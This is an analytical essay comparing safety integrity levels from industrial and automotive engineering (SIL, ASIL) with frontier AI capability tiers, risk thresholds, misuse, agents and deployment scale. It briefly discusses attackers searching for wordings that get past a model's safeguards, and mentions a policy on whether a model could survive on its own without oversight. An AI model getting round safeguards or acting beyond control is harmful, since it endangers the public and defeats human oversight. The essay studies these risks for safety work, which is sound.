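The nurse's rating is the least certain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how nurses in intensive care give infusions. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency, or when the doctor is busy, a nurse may go ahead on the understanding that the prescription will follow. The nurse then has no document to check the model's suggestion against. Staff may also be unable to see how the AI reached its answer, or may work somewhere they don't feel safe disagreeing with it. If conditions like these meant that fewer than 90% of nurses caught the error, the product would need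 ASIL D, whereas ASIL B would be enough on a ward where 99% caught it. The hospital could run trials to find out how many of its nurses catch the error, but the model's developer could not.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for grading engineers' uses of language models and relates it to the same three ratings. The scheme combines the impact of a wrong output, which corresponds to severity, with the model's autonomy, which the paper relates to controllability. Autonomy runs from level 0, where the model only improves what the user has written, to level 3, where its output takes effect without anyone checking it. The paper interprets exposure as how often or how widely people use the model, but leaves it out of the grid that gives the risk level.

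On this scale, the nurse and the patient would both be at level 1, because the model makes a suggestion and a person decides. The ASIL method separates them because controllability also depends on whether that person can recognise the mistake. For drug doses, that ability seems to matter more than who decides.

### Why the model has no level of its own

The three uses range from no ASIL to ASIL D, although the model is the same. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf thinks it would be just as unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task, because there are too many applications,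 each with its own risks.

Under ISO 26262, a part that serves several safety goals takes the highest ASIL among them, which would give a general-purpose model a single level. But nearly every such model would be ASIL D, because somebody will ask almost any chatbot about a drug dose. An advertising agency would then have to develop its slogan-writing tool as carefully as a carmaker develops brakes, and the scale would no longer distinguish between models.

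The rating also doesn't depend on how good the model is. Engineers assume the error has happened and rate what follows, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would make ASIL D easier to meet, but the patient's product would still be rated ASIL D. By contrast, a more capable model can move to a higher capability tier even if people keep using it for the same tasks.

### One death and a million deaths

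A single fatal overdose and a pandemic would both be rated S3 if a model helped cause them, because the severity scale stops at fatal injury and doesn't account for the number of deaths. This matters little for cars, since a crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles, but the harm from a general-purpose model has no such limit.

Engineers could add severity classes above S3. If each stood for ten times as many deaths as the class below it, a million deaths would be S9. With no control (C3), the ratings would add up to 13 even at the lowest exposure (E1), while ASIL D corresponds to a sum of 10. The table has no requirements for a sum of 13.

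The risk calculation fails for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" helps, because it limits what anyone must spend on reducing a risk. But if the loss is infinite, no amount of spending to reduce its probability is grossly disproportionate. The principle therefore helps only once someone has given the catastrophe a finite value, even a rough one.

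The scale also leaves out harm that isn't physical. In an example of bias in a language model, Khlaaf uses a severity class that covers manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may injure several people physically or mentally. ISO 26262 didn't need such a class because it covers vehicle systems such as brakes, which don't expose people to manipulation or radicalisation.

### Attackers and bystanders

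Exposure is how often a situation comes up in normal use. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one in a million possible wordings of a question about weapons. Someone who wasn't searching for a wording that works would almost never use one, so a team might choose E1. With S3 and C3, this gives ASIL A.

If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, an attacker who tries a million at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and a skilled attacker would not search at random. Once people know the wording, they can use it every time and pass it on. For them the exposure is effectively E4, which makes the level ASIL D. The rating is higher only because someone is looking for the gap in the safeguards, since the gap itself is no larger.

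Carmakers have a separate method for deliberate attacks, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), so they don't expect the ASIL table to deal with attackers by itself. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a paper on how self-driving cars perceive the road, cites a study that used TARA to examine attacks on traffic signs. It also cites an attempt to rate driving systems' exposure to known attacks without a complete TARA.

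Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which stops a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon involves both, because someone attacks the model to harm other people. Khlaaf would treat such a threat as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment, but engineers still lack a sensible exposure rating for it.

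Controllability has a similar problem. A driver can steer and a pedestrian may be able to jump clear, but the people a pathogen would infect don't know about the conversation. The only person present is the user, who in this case wants to cause harm. The developer's filters might block the answer, but engineers leave an item's own safety mechanisms out of the rating and count them only later, as a way of meeting the level. The rating therefore has to be C3.

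Every serious kind of misuse then gets S3, E4 and C3, which together give ASIL D. That rating is a fair warning, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to work first on pathogens, chemical weapons or attacks on hospital computers.

### When the model works as asked

A correct answer about how to grow a pathogen falls outside ISO 26262 because, unlike the overdose, it is not an error. The SOTIF standard, ISO (2022), includes hazards that come from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. The model's performance is not insufficient in this case, but one could say that its specification was, since it should have required the model to refuse.

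Khlaaf considers this distinction basic to system safety, and criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. A self-driving car, for example, must get into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must also not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users travelling at legal speeds to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

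A developer could similarly pair "answer questions about biology" with "refuse to help people make biological weapons". Failing to refuse would then be a malfunction that engineers could analyse. This seems to be the most promising way to bring misuse into the method, although they would be rating the refusal, not the whole model. The safety requirement would also be much vaguer than the car's. Instruments can measure 2 metres per second squared, but experts may disagree about whether an answer really helps someone make a weapon.

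### The model as an element out of context

Defenders of the ASIL method can reply that a model, like a microcontroller, could be a safety element out of context. The developer would publish its assumptions, and each company building a product on the model would rate its own use and check that the assumptions hold.

The developer could offer what ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) calls "ASIL capability", which is an element's ability to meet assumed safety requirements that carry a given ASIL. The developer would claim ASIL C only for the model's ability to meet a particular requirement, such as never suggesting a dose above a maximum that the hospital's software supplies, and not for the model as a whole. The developer's safety manual might state which languages and kinds of patient the tests covered, how often the model made serious errors, and that the developer expects a separate program to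 check every dose.

The hospital's supplier would also have to describe the product's setting. Khlaaf proposes using an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI, Khlaaf's version covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces, legally protected personal characteristics, and assets such as data. Under "people", the supplier would have to specify what the nurse is supposed to do, because just saying there is a human in the loop can hide the risk.

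McDermid and colleagues suggest passing the developer's knowledge to the supplier through what they tentatively call "deviation classes", which are general ways in which models go wrong. Developers would describe these classes, and product builders would work out what each could mean in their own setting. One class is *distributional shift*, where a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ in meaning or size. For the hospital, they might ask whether a model trained on adult patients would be used on a ward that treats children.

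This division of work suits the nurse's product well, because neither the supplier nor the developer could do the whole analysis alone. The supplier knows the drugs, the patients and the staff, and can add an ordinary program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. The developer knows how the model behaves in tests.

Analysing a part's safety without knowing how it will be used is harder than it sounds, even for simple parts. One of McDermid's team advised on a flat electric motor for cars, whose only function is to turn. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, fit one to each front wheel and another to the rear axle, or use the motor only at the back. Covering all these arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual design.

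The product builder may also know too little about the model. *What's Your Context*, a paper on general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, considers companies that integrate closed-source models, and warns that the complexity of their development can exceed what established assurance methods can handle. A supplier might use a second model to check the first, but McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, so both might accept the same wrong dose. A model may also change soon after the supplier has completed the analysis, whereas a chip maker's customers can rely on a finished design.

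### Agents with broad access

Suppose the hospital goes further and gives an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) access to patient records, the ordering system and staff email, and tells it to keep the ward supplied with medicines and sort out any problems. The supplier can no longer list the situations in which an error would matter, because the agent's decisions help create those situations.

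Engineers faced this difficulty earlier with self-driving cars. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that such cars face a virtually infinite number of situations, and that engineers can no longer look up exposure beforehand. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. A human driver who expects full braking may hit someone, so engineers would estimate how often drivers need to brake harder than that. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and keep its distance, so it may rarely need to brake harder than the limit.

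The supplier of the hospital's agent would be reasoning in a circle if it chose a low exposure rating because the agent will ask a doctor before changing a prescription. The safety analysis is supposed to establish, among other things, whether the agent reliably asks. Warg and colleagues warn of the same circular reasoning about cars.

They propose that engineers stop listing situations and instead set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from minor collisions to deaths. Engineers would then sort incidents into types that together cover every possibility, and give each type a share of the limit. For the agent, the types might include changing a prescription without approval, letting a medicine run out and sending records to the wrong person.

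The method looks useful for agents, but the data it needs would be much harder to get. Carmakers can use accident databases to estimate how often a collision above a certain speed kills a pedestrian. Nobody has a comparable record for agents that manage medicines, and the list of possible incidents grows with every system the agent can access.

The supplier can make an agent easier to rate by narrowing its access. An agent that can only read stock levels and draft orders for a pharmacist to approve is close to the nurse's product, and engineers could rate it in much the same way. The element-out-of-context approach can work for agents if the limits on access are real controls and not just instructions in a prompt. However, many customers want agents because they can work across many systems, and a rating becomes less meaningful as an agent's access grows.

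### Misuse that no product builder intends

The advertising agency's tool got the lowest result in the exercise, QM, which requires only ordinary quality procedures. The agency's analysis covered bad advertisements, and nothing in it was wrong. But a user could also ask the tool how to make a nerve agent, and the model behind it has the same knowledge as the model behind the hospital's product.

An attacker can choose among all the products built on the model and will prefer the least protected one. If safeguards depended only on each builder's rating, they would be weakest in the products with the most harmless purposes. An advertising agency could help by restricting its tool to advertising. But it probably has no chemists to test the restriction, and thousands of other builders would have to do the same.

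A warning in the safety manual wouldn't solve the problem either. When a chip maker assumes a stable power supply, the carmaker checks the assumption because it wants the car to be safe. If a model developer assumes that nobody will ask for help with weapons, an attacker deliberately breaks the assumption.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish between products that companies adapt from general-purpose models and the direct use of such models, where people may download one and apply it to whatever they like. Direct use may involve no separate product builder. If the patient at home is using the developer's own chatbot, the developer is also the product builder and could rate medical advice as one of the chatbot's uses. When someone downloads the weights and uses the model directly, only that user is left to assign a level.

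Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model doesn't produce harm on its own, because a biological attack also needs a person with hostile intent and the resources to act on the information. In their view, thresholds for dangerous abilities often mix up the model, the system around it and society, and people need to separate these to address the risk properly. The distinction is useful because measures against an attack can include controls on laboratory materials as well as filters. But the agency can't see a user's intentions or control the sale of pathogens, and only the developer can change what the model will reveal in every product that relies on it. That is a strong reason to apply safeguards against this kind of misuse to the model, whatever safety levels the products have.

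### Upstream and downstream hazards

Model developers and product builders see different hazards mainly because they have different information. A developer can test whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent, but doesn't know that a particular hospital ward is short of staff at night. The company that builds the hospital's product on that model knows about the staffing, but has little reason to think about nerve agents.

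The same test result can also matter more in one product than in another. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to jailbreak models have succeeded in tens of per cent of tests, whereas traditional safety targets may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours. They add that nobody can tell how bad the jailbreak figure is without knowing the context. It matters a great deal in a public chatbot but hardly at all in the nurse's product, because a nurse who wants a safe dose has no reason to attack the model.

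They suggest that the abilities in Google DeepMind's framework are what safety engineers call "particular risks". The standard example is an aircraft engine that breaks apart and whose fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers study such an event separately because it affects several systems that they would otherwise analyse one by one. The comparison fits misuse well, since a model's knowledge of weapons is not confined to one product.

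Some hazards don't clearly belong to either side. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, for example, becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A hospital would have to count it as soon as it could hurt one patient, while a developer concerned with catastrophes might not count it at all. If the same flaw harmed a few patients in each of many hospitals, every supplier would see a small local problem.

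McDermid and colleagues would divide regulation along similar lines. Regulators of shipping, medicine and other fields would assess products in their own fields. National AI regulators would handle direct uses of general-purpose models and risks that cross several fields, such as booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. Field regulators would report wider problems to the AI regulators and draw on their knowledge of the models. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for instance, could judge whether an AI voyage planner keeps ships from running aground, but it has neither the legal power nor the capacity to assess risks outside shipping.

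## How closely does each scale track actual risk?

Engineers and AI developers use safety levels to decide how much protection is enough, so it matters whether a higher level means a higher risk. Engineers derive a SIL from estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is, though they can seldom measure whether software meets the failure rate that the level requires. AI developers can test whether a model has reached a capability tier, but they rarely say how likely the resulting harm is.

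### Thresholds without a stated risk

Before anyone could work out a SIL for the storage tank, its operator had to decide how often an overflow would be tolerable. Developers of frontier models mostly skip this step. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises them for having no defined risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. Developers set limits on what a model can do, which is a source of risk, but don't specify what likelihood of harm is acceptable. Campos and colleagues fear that risk could then keep rising as models improve, while the safeguards become less and less adequate.

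A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic training. A model might help only one in ten of these people, or one in a thousand. Without a stated limit on the likelihood of an attack, nobody can say whether such a model should count as crossing the threshold, or whether models just below it are safe enough.

Words such as "unlikely" have the same weakness. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic called an ASL-3 model unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the real world. People might call both a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 1,000 chance unlikely, though the first would be much more alarming. If such a model did survive on its own, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had misjudged the risk or been unlucky.

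*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with risk management standards such as ISO 31000. It finds that the developers' thresholds tend to be linked only implicitly to likelihood and severity. The frameworks rely heavily on model tests, but leave unclear how a test result translates into a risk and how the results of several tests combine. Many also start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards describe how to look for dangers, so a risk that isn't on the list may not affect any tier.

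The same tier may also represent different levels of risk in different domains. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds called CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-4 for automated research, and OpenAI uses "High" for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such tiers correspond to the same combination of severity and probability. If one High-rated danger were a hundred times as risky as another, a developer that spent equally on both would be unknowingly misallocating its money.

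Although Anthropic's Risk Reports now describe the remaining risk, its thresholds still don't include an acceptable probability.

### Using risk to set the capability threshold

The obvious remedy is a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the annual risk that a plant kills a given member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

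Koessler and colleagues agree that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, and that ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for instance when malicious people can't get access to the model. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. There have been few incidents, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates if they need them to release a product.

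They recommend using risk estimates at an earlier stage. A company first states what risk it would accept, say an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. It then draws up a risk model, which traces the path from the AI's advice to the harm, and estimates what level of ability would push the risk over the limit. The company uses this estimate, along with other considerations such as expert judgement, to set its capability threshold. It can then test each new AI model for that ability instead of estimating the chance of an attack from scratch.

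This seems a sensible way to make decisions, but much of the objection still applies. The estimate is just as uncertain when a company uses it to set a threshold as when the company uses it to judge a release. The advantage is that people make the estimate earlier, when no finished product depends on the answer, and outsiders can challenge it if the company publishes it. Koessler and colleagues also suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the weapon and releasing it. That would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total.

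Choosing the acceptable risk would still be hard. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's first policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), surveys risk tolerances for events that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum tolerable frequency ranges from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, and the "broadly acceptable" frequency is generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested placing the ASL-4 threshold in the maximum range and the ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range, and thought Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than that. But the maximum alone varies by a factor of a million, so copying another industry's limit doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide.

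### Putting numbers on AI risk

Campos and colleagues propose a more direct link between risk and safeguards. A developer chooses a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, and a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. In their hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must protect it at the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

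Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerable risk, the risk indicator and the control indicator, the third follows. The same was true of the tolerable rate, demand rate and failure probability in the tank calculation. But the tank's operator only had to divide one number by another, while a developer has to ask experts how a test score relates to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, surveying experts on which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. They admit that such links remain hard to establish.

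*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues measure how far AI reduces an attacker's costs at the bottlenecks of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps and estimate a baseline without AI. They then use test scores and other indicators to judge how AI would change each step, and combine the results statistically. Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk.

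In a simplified example with made-up figures, a criminal group attempts 100 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, succeeds in 5% and causes $1 million of damage each time, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts by writing the phishing messages and raised the success rate to 8% by improving the malware, the expected damage would be $16 million. A safeguard that stopped only the help with phishing would reduce it to $8 million. Estimates like these could help a developer choose between safeguards even if the dollar figures were rough.

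Cybercrime suits this method because attacks are common and leave records. For rare or novel catastrophes, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If a model's yearly chance of causing a pandemic were estimated at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, its developer would not know whether it was below a limit of 1 in 100,000. A single score would hide this uncertainty, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that such scores can create a false sense of precision.

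A developer with good estimates for each danger would still have to add them up. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators used to limit the risk from each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. The regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which allowed about the same total risk. AI developers tend to judge each danger separately, and their frameworks often have no explicit criteria for total risk, as Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026.

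### Does software reach the failure rate its SIL implies?

Unlike capability tiers, SILs come with numbers, but critics have long doubted that these numbers mean much for software. A new program has no failure record like a valve's, and engineers can't practically test it for long enough to show that dangerous failures are very rare. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) concludes that when a system depends on software or complex chips, engineers can't use measurement to support a claim that it meets a SIL.

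Redmill argues that following the standard's SIL 3 process increases confidence in the software but doesn't prove its failure rate. The standard's reliance on prescribed techniques tempts people to conclude wrongly that a system required to meet SIL 3 must do so because they followed the process. Johnson, in the lecture slides *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls this argument circular, because engineers turn to a recommended process when they can't measure the failure rate, and then have no clear way to measure whether the process worked. Redmill also quotes a similar, earlier point from Lindsay and McDermid's *A systematic approach to software safety integrity levels* (1997), which calls for criteria for judging how thoroughly engineers followed the process and checked the product.

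Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, argues that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates, and uses a formula to show how large the gap can be. If developers fix each fault after its first failure and the tests resemble real use, then

failure rate ≤ remaining faults ÷ (e × hours of testing)

where e is about 2.718. Bishop applied this to a real program of 200,000 lines, written with a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of testing, one remaining fault gives a worst case of about 2,880 hours between dangerous failures (2.718 × 1,060), and two faults give half that. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours.

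The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably too pessimistic. But even an optimistic estimate of 14,000 hours, which Bishop considers unjustified, falls far short of SIL 1. The software was still good enough for its purpose because other protections greatly reduced the effect of its dangerous failures. This is only one program, but Bishop describes the data as fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

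The length of a program also matters. The prescribed techniques are the same for 10,000 lines of code as for 200,000, but the same process leaves roughly twenty times as many faults in the longer program. Bishop calculates that the shorter one could meet SIL 1 with enough testing.

The link between techniques and failure rates is weak partly because IEC 61508 ranks the techniques by the engineering judgement of experts who had little data. The railway software standard EN 50128 lists the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their target failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

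*Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) argues that SILs damage safety and that engineers should abandon them. It cites German and Mooney's analysis of aircraft software, which found no significant difference in defects between software developed to the two strictest levels of the aviation standard. The programming language seemed to matter much more. C code had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for rigorous checking, had one in every 250.

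The analysis compared two neighbouring levels, so it can't show that strict and lenient processes give the same results. But it casts doubt on the idea that one step up the scale makes software ten times as reliable. Thomas also says the methods that do reduce defects save money. If so, developers should use them at every level.

### When a level becomes a product label

People often attach a SIL to a product instead of a safety function. O'Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, gives "This PLC CPU is rated SIL3" as an example of this shorthand (a PLC is an industrial controller). Redmill considers it wrong to say that a component has a SIL, because safety depends on the application. McDermid (2002) similarly argues that software can't be safe or unsafe by itself, because it isn't toxic and doesn't have much energy.

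The label doesn't show which kind of dependability an application needs. In Redmill's example, an emergency communications link may work well enough despite frequent failures if each is very short. When an air traffic control system crashed during a routine test, it took about an hour to return to service. That system needed quick recovery as well as a low failure rate. A safety function can also cause harm by acting at the wrong time, for instance if a fire system releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire.

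Level 3 in one standard may not be equivalent to level 3 in another. IEC 61508 bases the level on the necessary reduction in risk, while a 1994 guideline for car software based it only on how hard the vehicle would be to control after a failure. Redmill warns that people who cite a level without naming the standard will cause confusion.

### The defence of SILs

Despite these criticisms, Redmill thinks engineers should keep SILs as a convenient tool for setting a target and choosing how rigorous development should be, provided they also carry out a thorough safety analysis. On this view, most of the trouble comes from treating the target as proof that the system has met it.

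One contributor to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, offers a more technical defence. The contributor argues that IEC 61508 deliberately gives software a grade called *systematic capability* instead of a probability of failure. The grade expresses how suitable the software is for a function with a given SIL, so software with grade 3 can serve in a SIL 3 function. If that's right, Bishop and Thomas are criticising a promise that the standard doesn't make about software. The reply is fair, but developers who follow the standard can still claim the target failure rate for the whole function, including its software.

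Evidence from use would be a stronger defence. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a paper from a railway engineering conference, argues that engineers can work out the failure rates that systems in service have achieved. It cites Shooman's study of American aviation databases, which suggests that some critical software has failed less than once in 10 million hours, but adds that such studies are hard to find. Shooman's result makes it plausible that careful development can produce very dependable software, but it doesn't show how much the techniques prescribed for each level contributed.

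### Total risk and added risk

The tank's operator has to keep the total rate of harm, or *absolute risk*, below a limit, even if a neighbour's tanks overflow just as often. AI developers often consider *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond a baseline, such as the risk other models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI uses the term explicitly and that Microsoft aims to address the marginal risks of its models. Similarly, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art.

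Marginal risk is often the right measure for decisions about a single model. If a model only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine, blocking its answers prevents very little harm. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks. They would express the increase in absolute terms, such as the number of extra deaths, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

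The choice of baseline can completely change how much risk a model appears to add. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. If the yearly chance of some attack starts at 1% and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance reaches 2% after ten models, although no developer has reported a large increase. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this if the company also counts the risk added by earlier models.

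Comparing a model only with competitors' models can also understate the risk they create together. If five companies offer models that could help with the same attack, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, because attackers would use one of the others. Yet the five together may be responsible for a large increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies also include models they expect from competitors in the comparison, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

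Anthropic's 2026 policy uses both total risk and the risk added by Anthropic's own models. Its recommendations for the industry mostly concern total risk, while Anthropic's own promises depend partly on what competitors do. For example, Anthropic promises a delay when it is clearly ahead at the research threshold, so that its own model would account for most of the added risk. When competitors have similar models, Anthropic may argue that its own adds little risk, but it needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to rely heavily on this argument.

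The approval rule makes the argument harder to use casually, and separating the company's plans from its recommendations makes it easier to see where its efforts alone fall short of what would be safe. But the approval rule doesn't limit the total risk. In a close race, the company could make the same argument for one model after another, and the board and the trust would have to decide when the total risk had become too high.

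### What each scale measures and assumes

A SIL grades how far a safety function must reduce a risk, so it isn't a direct measure of risk either. Two tanks may each have a shut-off that reduces overflows by a factor of 2,000, which makes both shut-offs SIL 3. If the first tank would otherwise overflow every ten years and the second every thousand, the first will overflow once in 20,000 years and the second once in 2 million.

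The SIL method works best for simple hardware that has one job and good failure data. It assumes that the tolerable risk chosen at the start was right, that engineers estimated the demand rate correctly, that separate protections fail independently, and that the software is as reliable as its rating under the standard implies. Redmill points out that the method conflicts with the British principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, because engineers learn what is practicable only during design, after they have set the SIL.

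Capability tiers are best at recording what a model can do, often before anyone outside the company can use it. Using them to measure risk assumes that the rest of the world stays much the same. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its customers' orders, a model's advice on pathogens would probably become less dangerous, but the model would stay in the same tier. It would also stay there if twice as many people wanted to make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues list both society's preparedness and the number of malicious actors among the factors that, along with a model's capabilities, determine risk.

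## Does either scale count how widely a model is used?

Neither scale directly counts how widely a system is used. A car part keeps the same ASIL however many cars the company sells, and most capability thresholds don't depend on how many people use a model. A SIL partly reflects use, because it depends on how often the safety function has to act. Regulators in Europe and China have started to count users, though mostly alongside other factors.

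*Deployment scale* means how many people and systems use a model, how often, and with what access. Increasing it can multiply the harm from a model by thousands, even if the model doesn't change.

### The same model in a small and a large service

Suppose one conversation in 10 million with a model ends in serious harm, perhaps because the model tells someone having a heart attack to lie down and rest. The number of cases of serious harm then depends on how many conversations there are.

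| Conversations a day | Expected serious cases | Rate needed to keep cases to one in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | One in 100 days | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 million | One a day | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 100 a day | 1 in 100 billion |

The model has the same capability in every row, so its tier is also the same. But for the largest service to have as few cases as the smallest, its rate of cases per conversation would have to be 10,000 times lower. The entire SIL table for low demand spans the same factor.

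How widely a model is used also affects what its developer can find out before release. Testers would need about 30 million realistic conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. The smallest service handles that many in 300 days, and the largest in 43 minutes. The developer of a very popular model will therefore often learn about rare faults from its users. The smallest service has a 37% chance of running for its first 100 days without a case, and its developer might wrongly conclude that the fault doesn't exist.

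The benefits also grow with use. The largest service may send many people to hospital in time, so 100 cases a day aren't proof that it should close, but they do affect how much its developer should spend on a remedy. Suppose a $10 million project would halve the rate of serious cases. It would prevent about two cases a year in the smallest service, at more than $5 million each, and about 18,000 a year in the largest, at roughly $550 each. Under the British principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, the largest service's developer would have almost no excuse for refusing to fund the project.

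All this assumes that the rate stays constant as the service grows, but it may not. Early users of a new product are often technically skilled, while later users may include more children and more people who are ill.

### Where use enters a SIL

The SIL calculation accounts for use through the demand rate, which was once in ten years for the storage tank. If the operator filled the tank twice as often, it would probably come close to overfilling twice as often. The shut-off could then be allowed to fail on at most 2.5 in 10,000 demands instead of 5, which is a stricter requirement but still within SIL 3.

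The number of tanks affects the required SIL only if the operator sets one limit for the whole site. With ten identical tanks and a site limit of one overflow in 20,000 years, each shut-off may fail on at most 0.5 in 10,000 demands, which requires SIL 4. If the operator applies the same limit to each tank separately, SIL 3 is enough for every shut-off, and the site has an overflow about once in 2,000 years. The calculation works with either limit, so someone has to decide whose risk the limit should restrict.

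### Why fleet size doesn't change an ASIL

The exposure rating in ISO 26262 describes how often a single car is in a given driving situation, not how many people a fault could reach. In Part 3, clause 6.4.3.6, ISO forbids engineers to consider how many vehicles have the item being assessed when they estimate exposure.

In a note to the clause, ISO has engineers assume that every vehicle has the item. A carmaker that fits lane centring to one car in fifty therefore can't argue that exposure is low because most cars don't have it. Exposure can still depend on where the company sells the car, since engineers use a representative sample of driving situations in the target markets. A car for Norway might get a higher exposure rating for icy roads than one for Spain, but selling ten times as many in Norway wouldn't change the rating.

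The rule stops a company from using small sales to lower an ASIL, but it also means large sales never raise one. Suppose 10 million cars each drive 300 hours a year and have one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, the ASIL D limit for hardware.

10,000,000 × 300 ÷ 100,000,000 = 30 failures a year

A company with 10,000 such cars would have one failure in about 33 years. Both companies meet the limit equally well. Not every failure would injure someone, because some happen at harmless moments and some drivers cope, but the larger company should still expect regular accidents.

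This rule is sensible for cars because someone who buys a rare car deserves the same protection as someone who buys a popular one. A popular car also mostly replaces other cars, so one company's success needn't add to the total number of accidents. This second argument is weaker for AI. Some conversations with a new model replace conversations with an older one, but others replace a call to a doctor, and many would not otherwise have happened.

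### Individual and societal risk

Safety engineers distinguish between *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person comes to harm over some period, and *societal risk*, how often harm of a given size happens in a whole population. In the car example, each driver has about a 1 in 333,000 chance of a dangerous failure in a year (300 ÷ 100,000,000), whichever company made the car, but the number of failures across the population differs between the companies by a factor of a thousand.

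The ASIL method is mainly about individual risk. ISO notes that the assessment focuses on harm to "each person potentially at risk", including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Engineers may choose a higher severity class when an event causes a combination of injuries, but S3 is the highest available.

Industries in which one accident can kill many people often also limit societal risk, using a frequency–number (F–N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often accidents kill at least N people. A regulator draws a downward-sloping line and compares a plant's curve with it. The curve can be acceptable for small accidents but cross the line for large ones.

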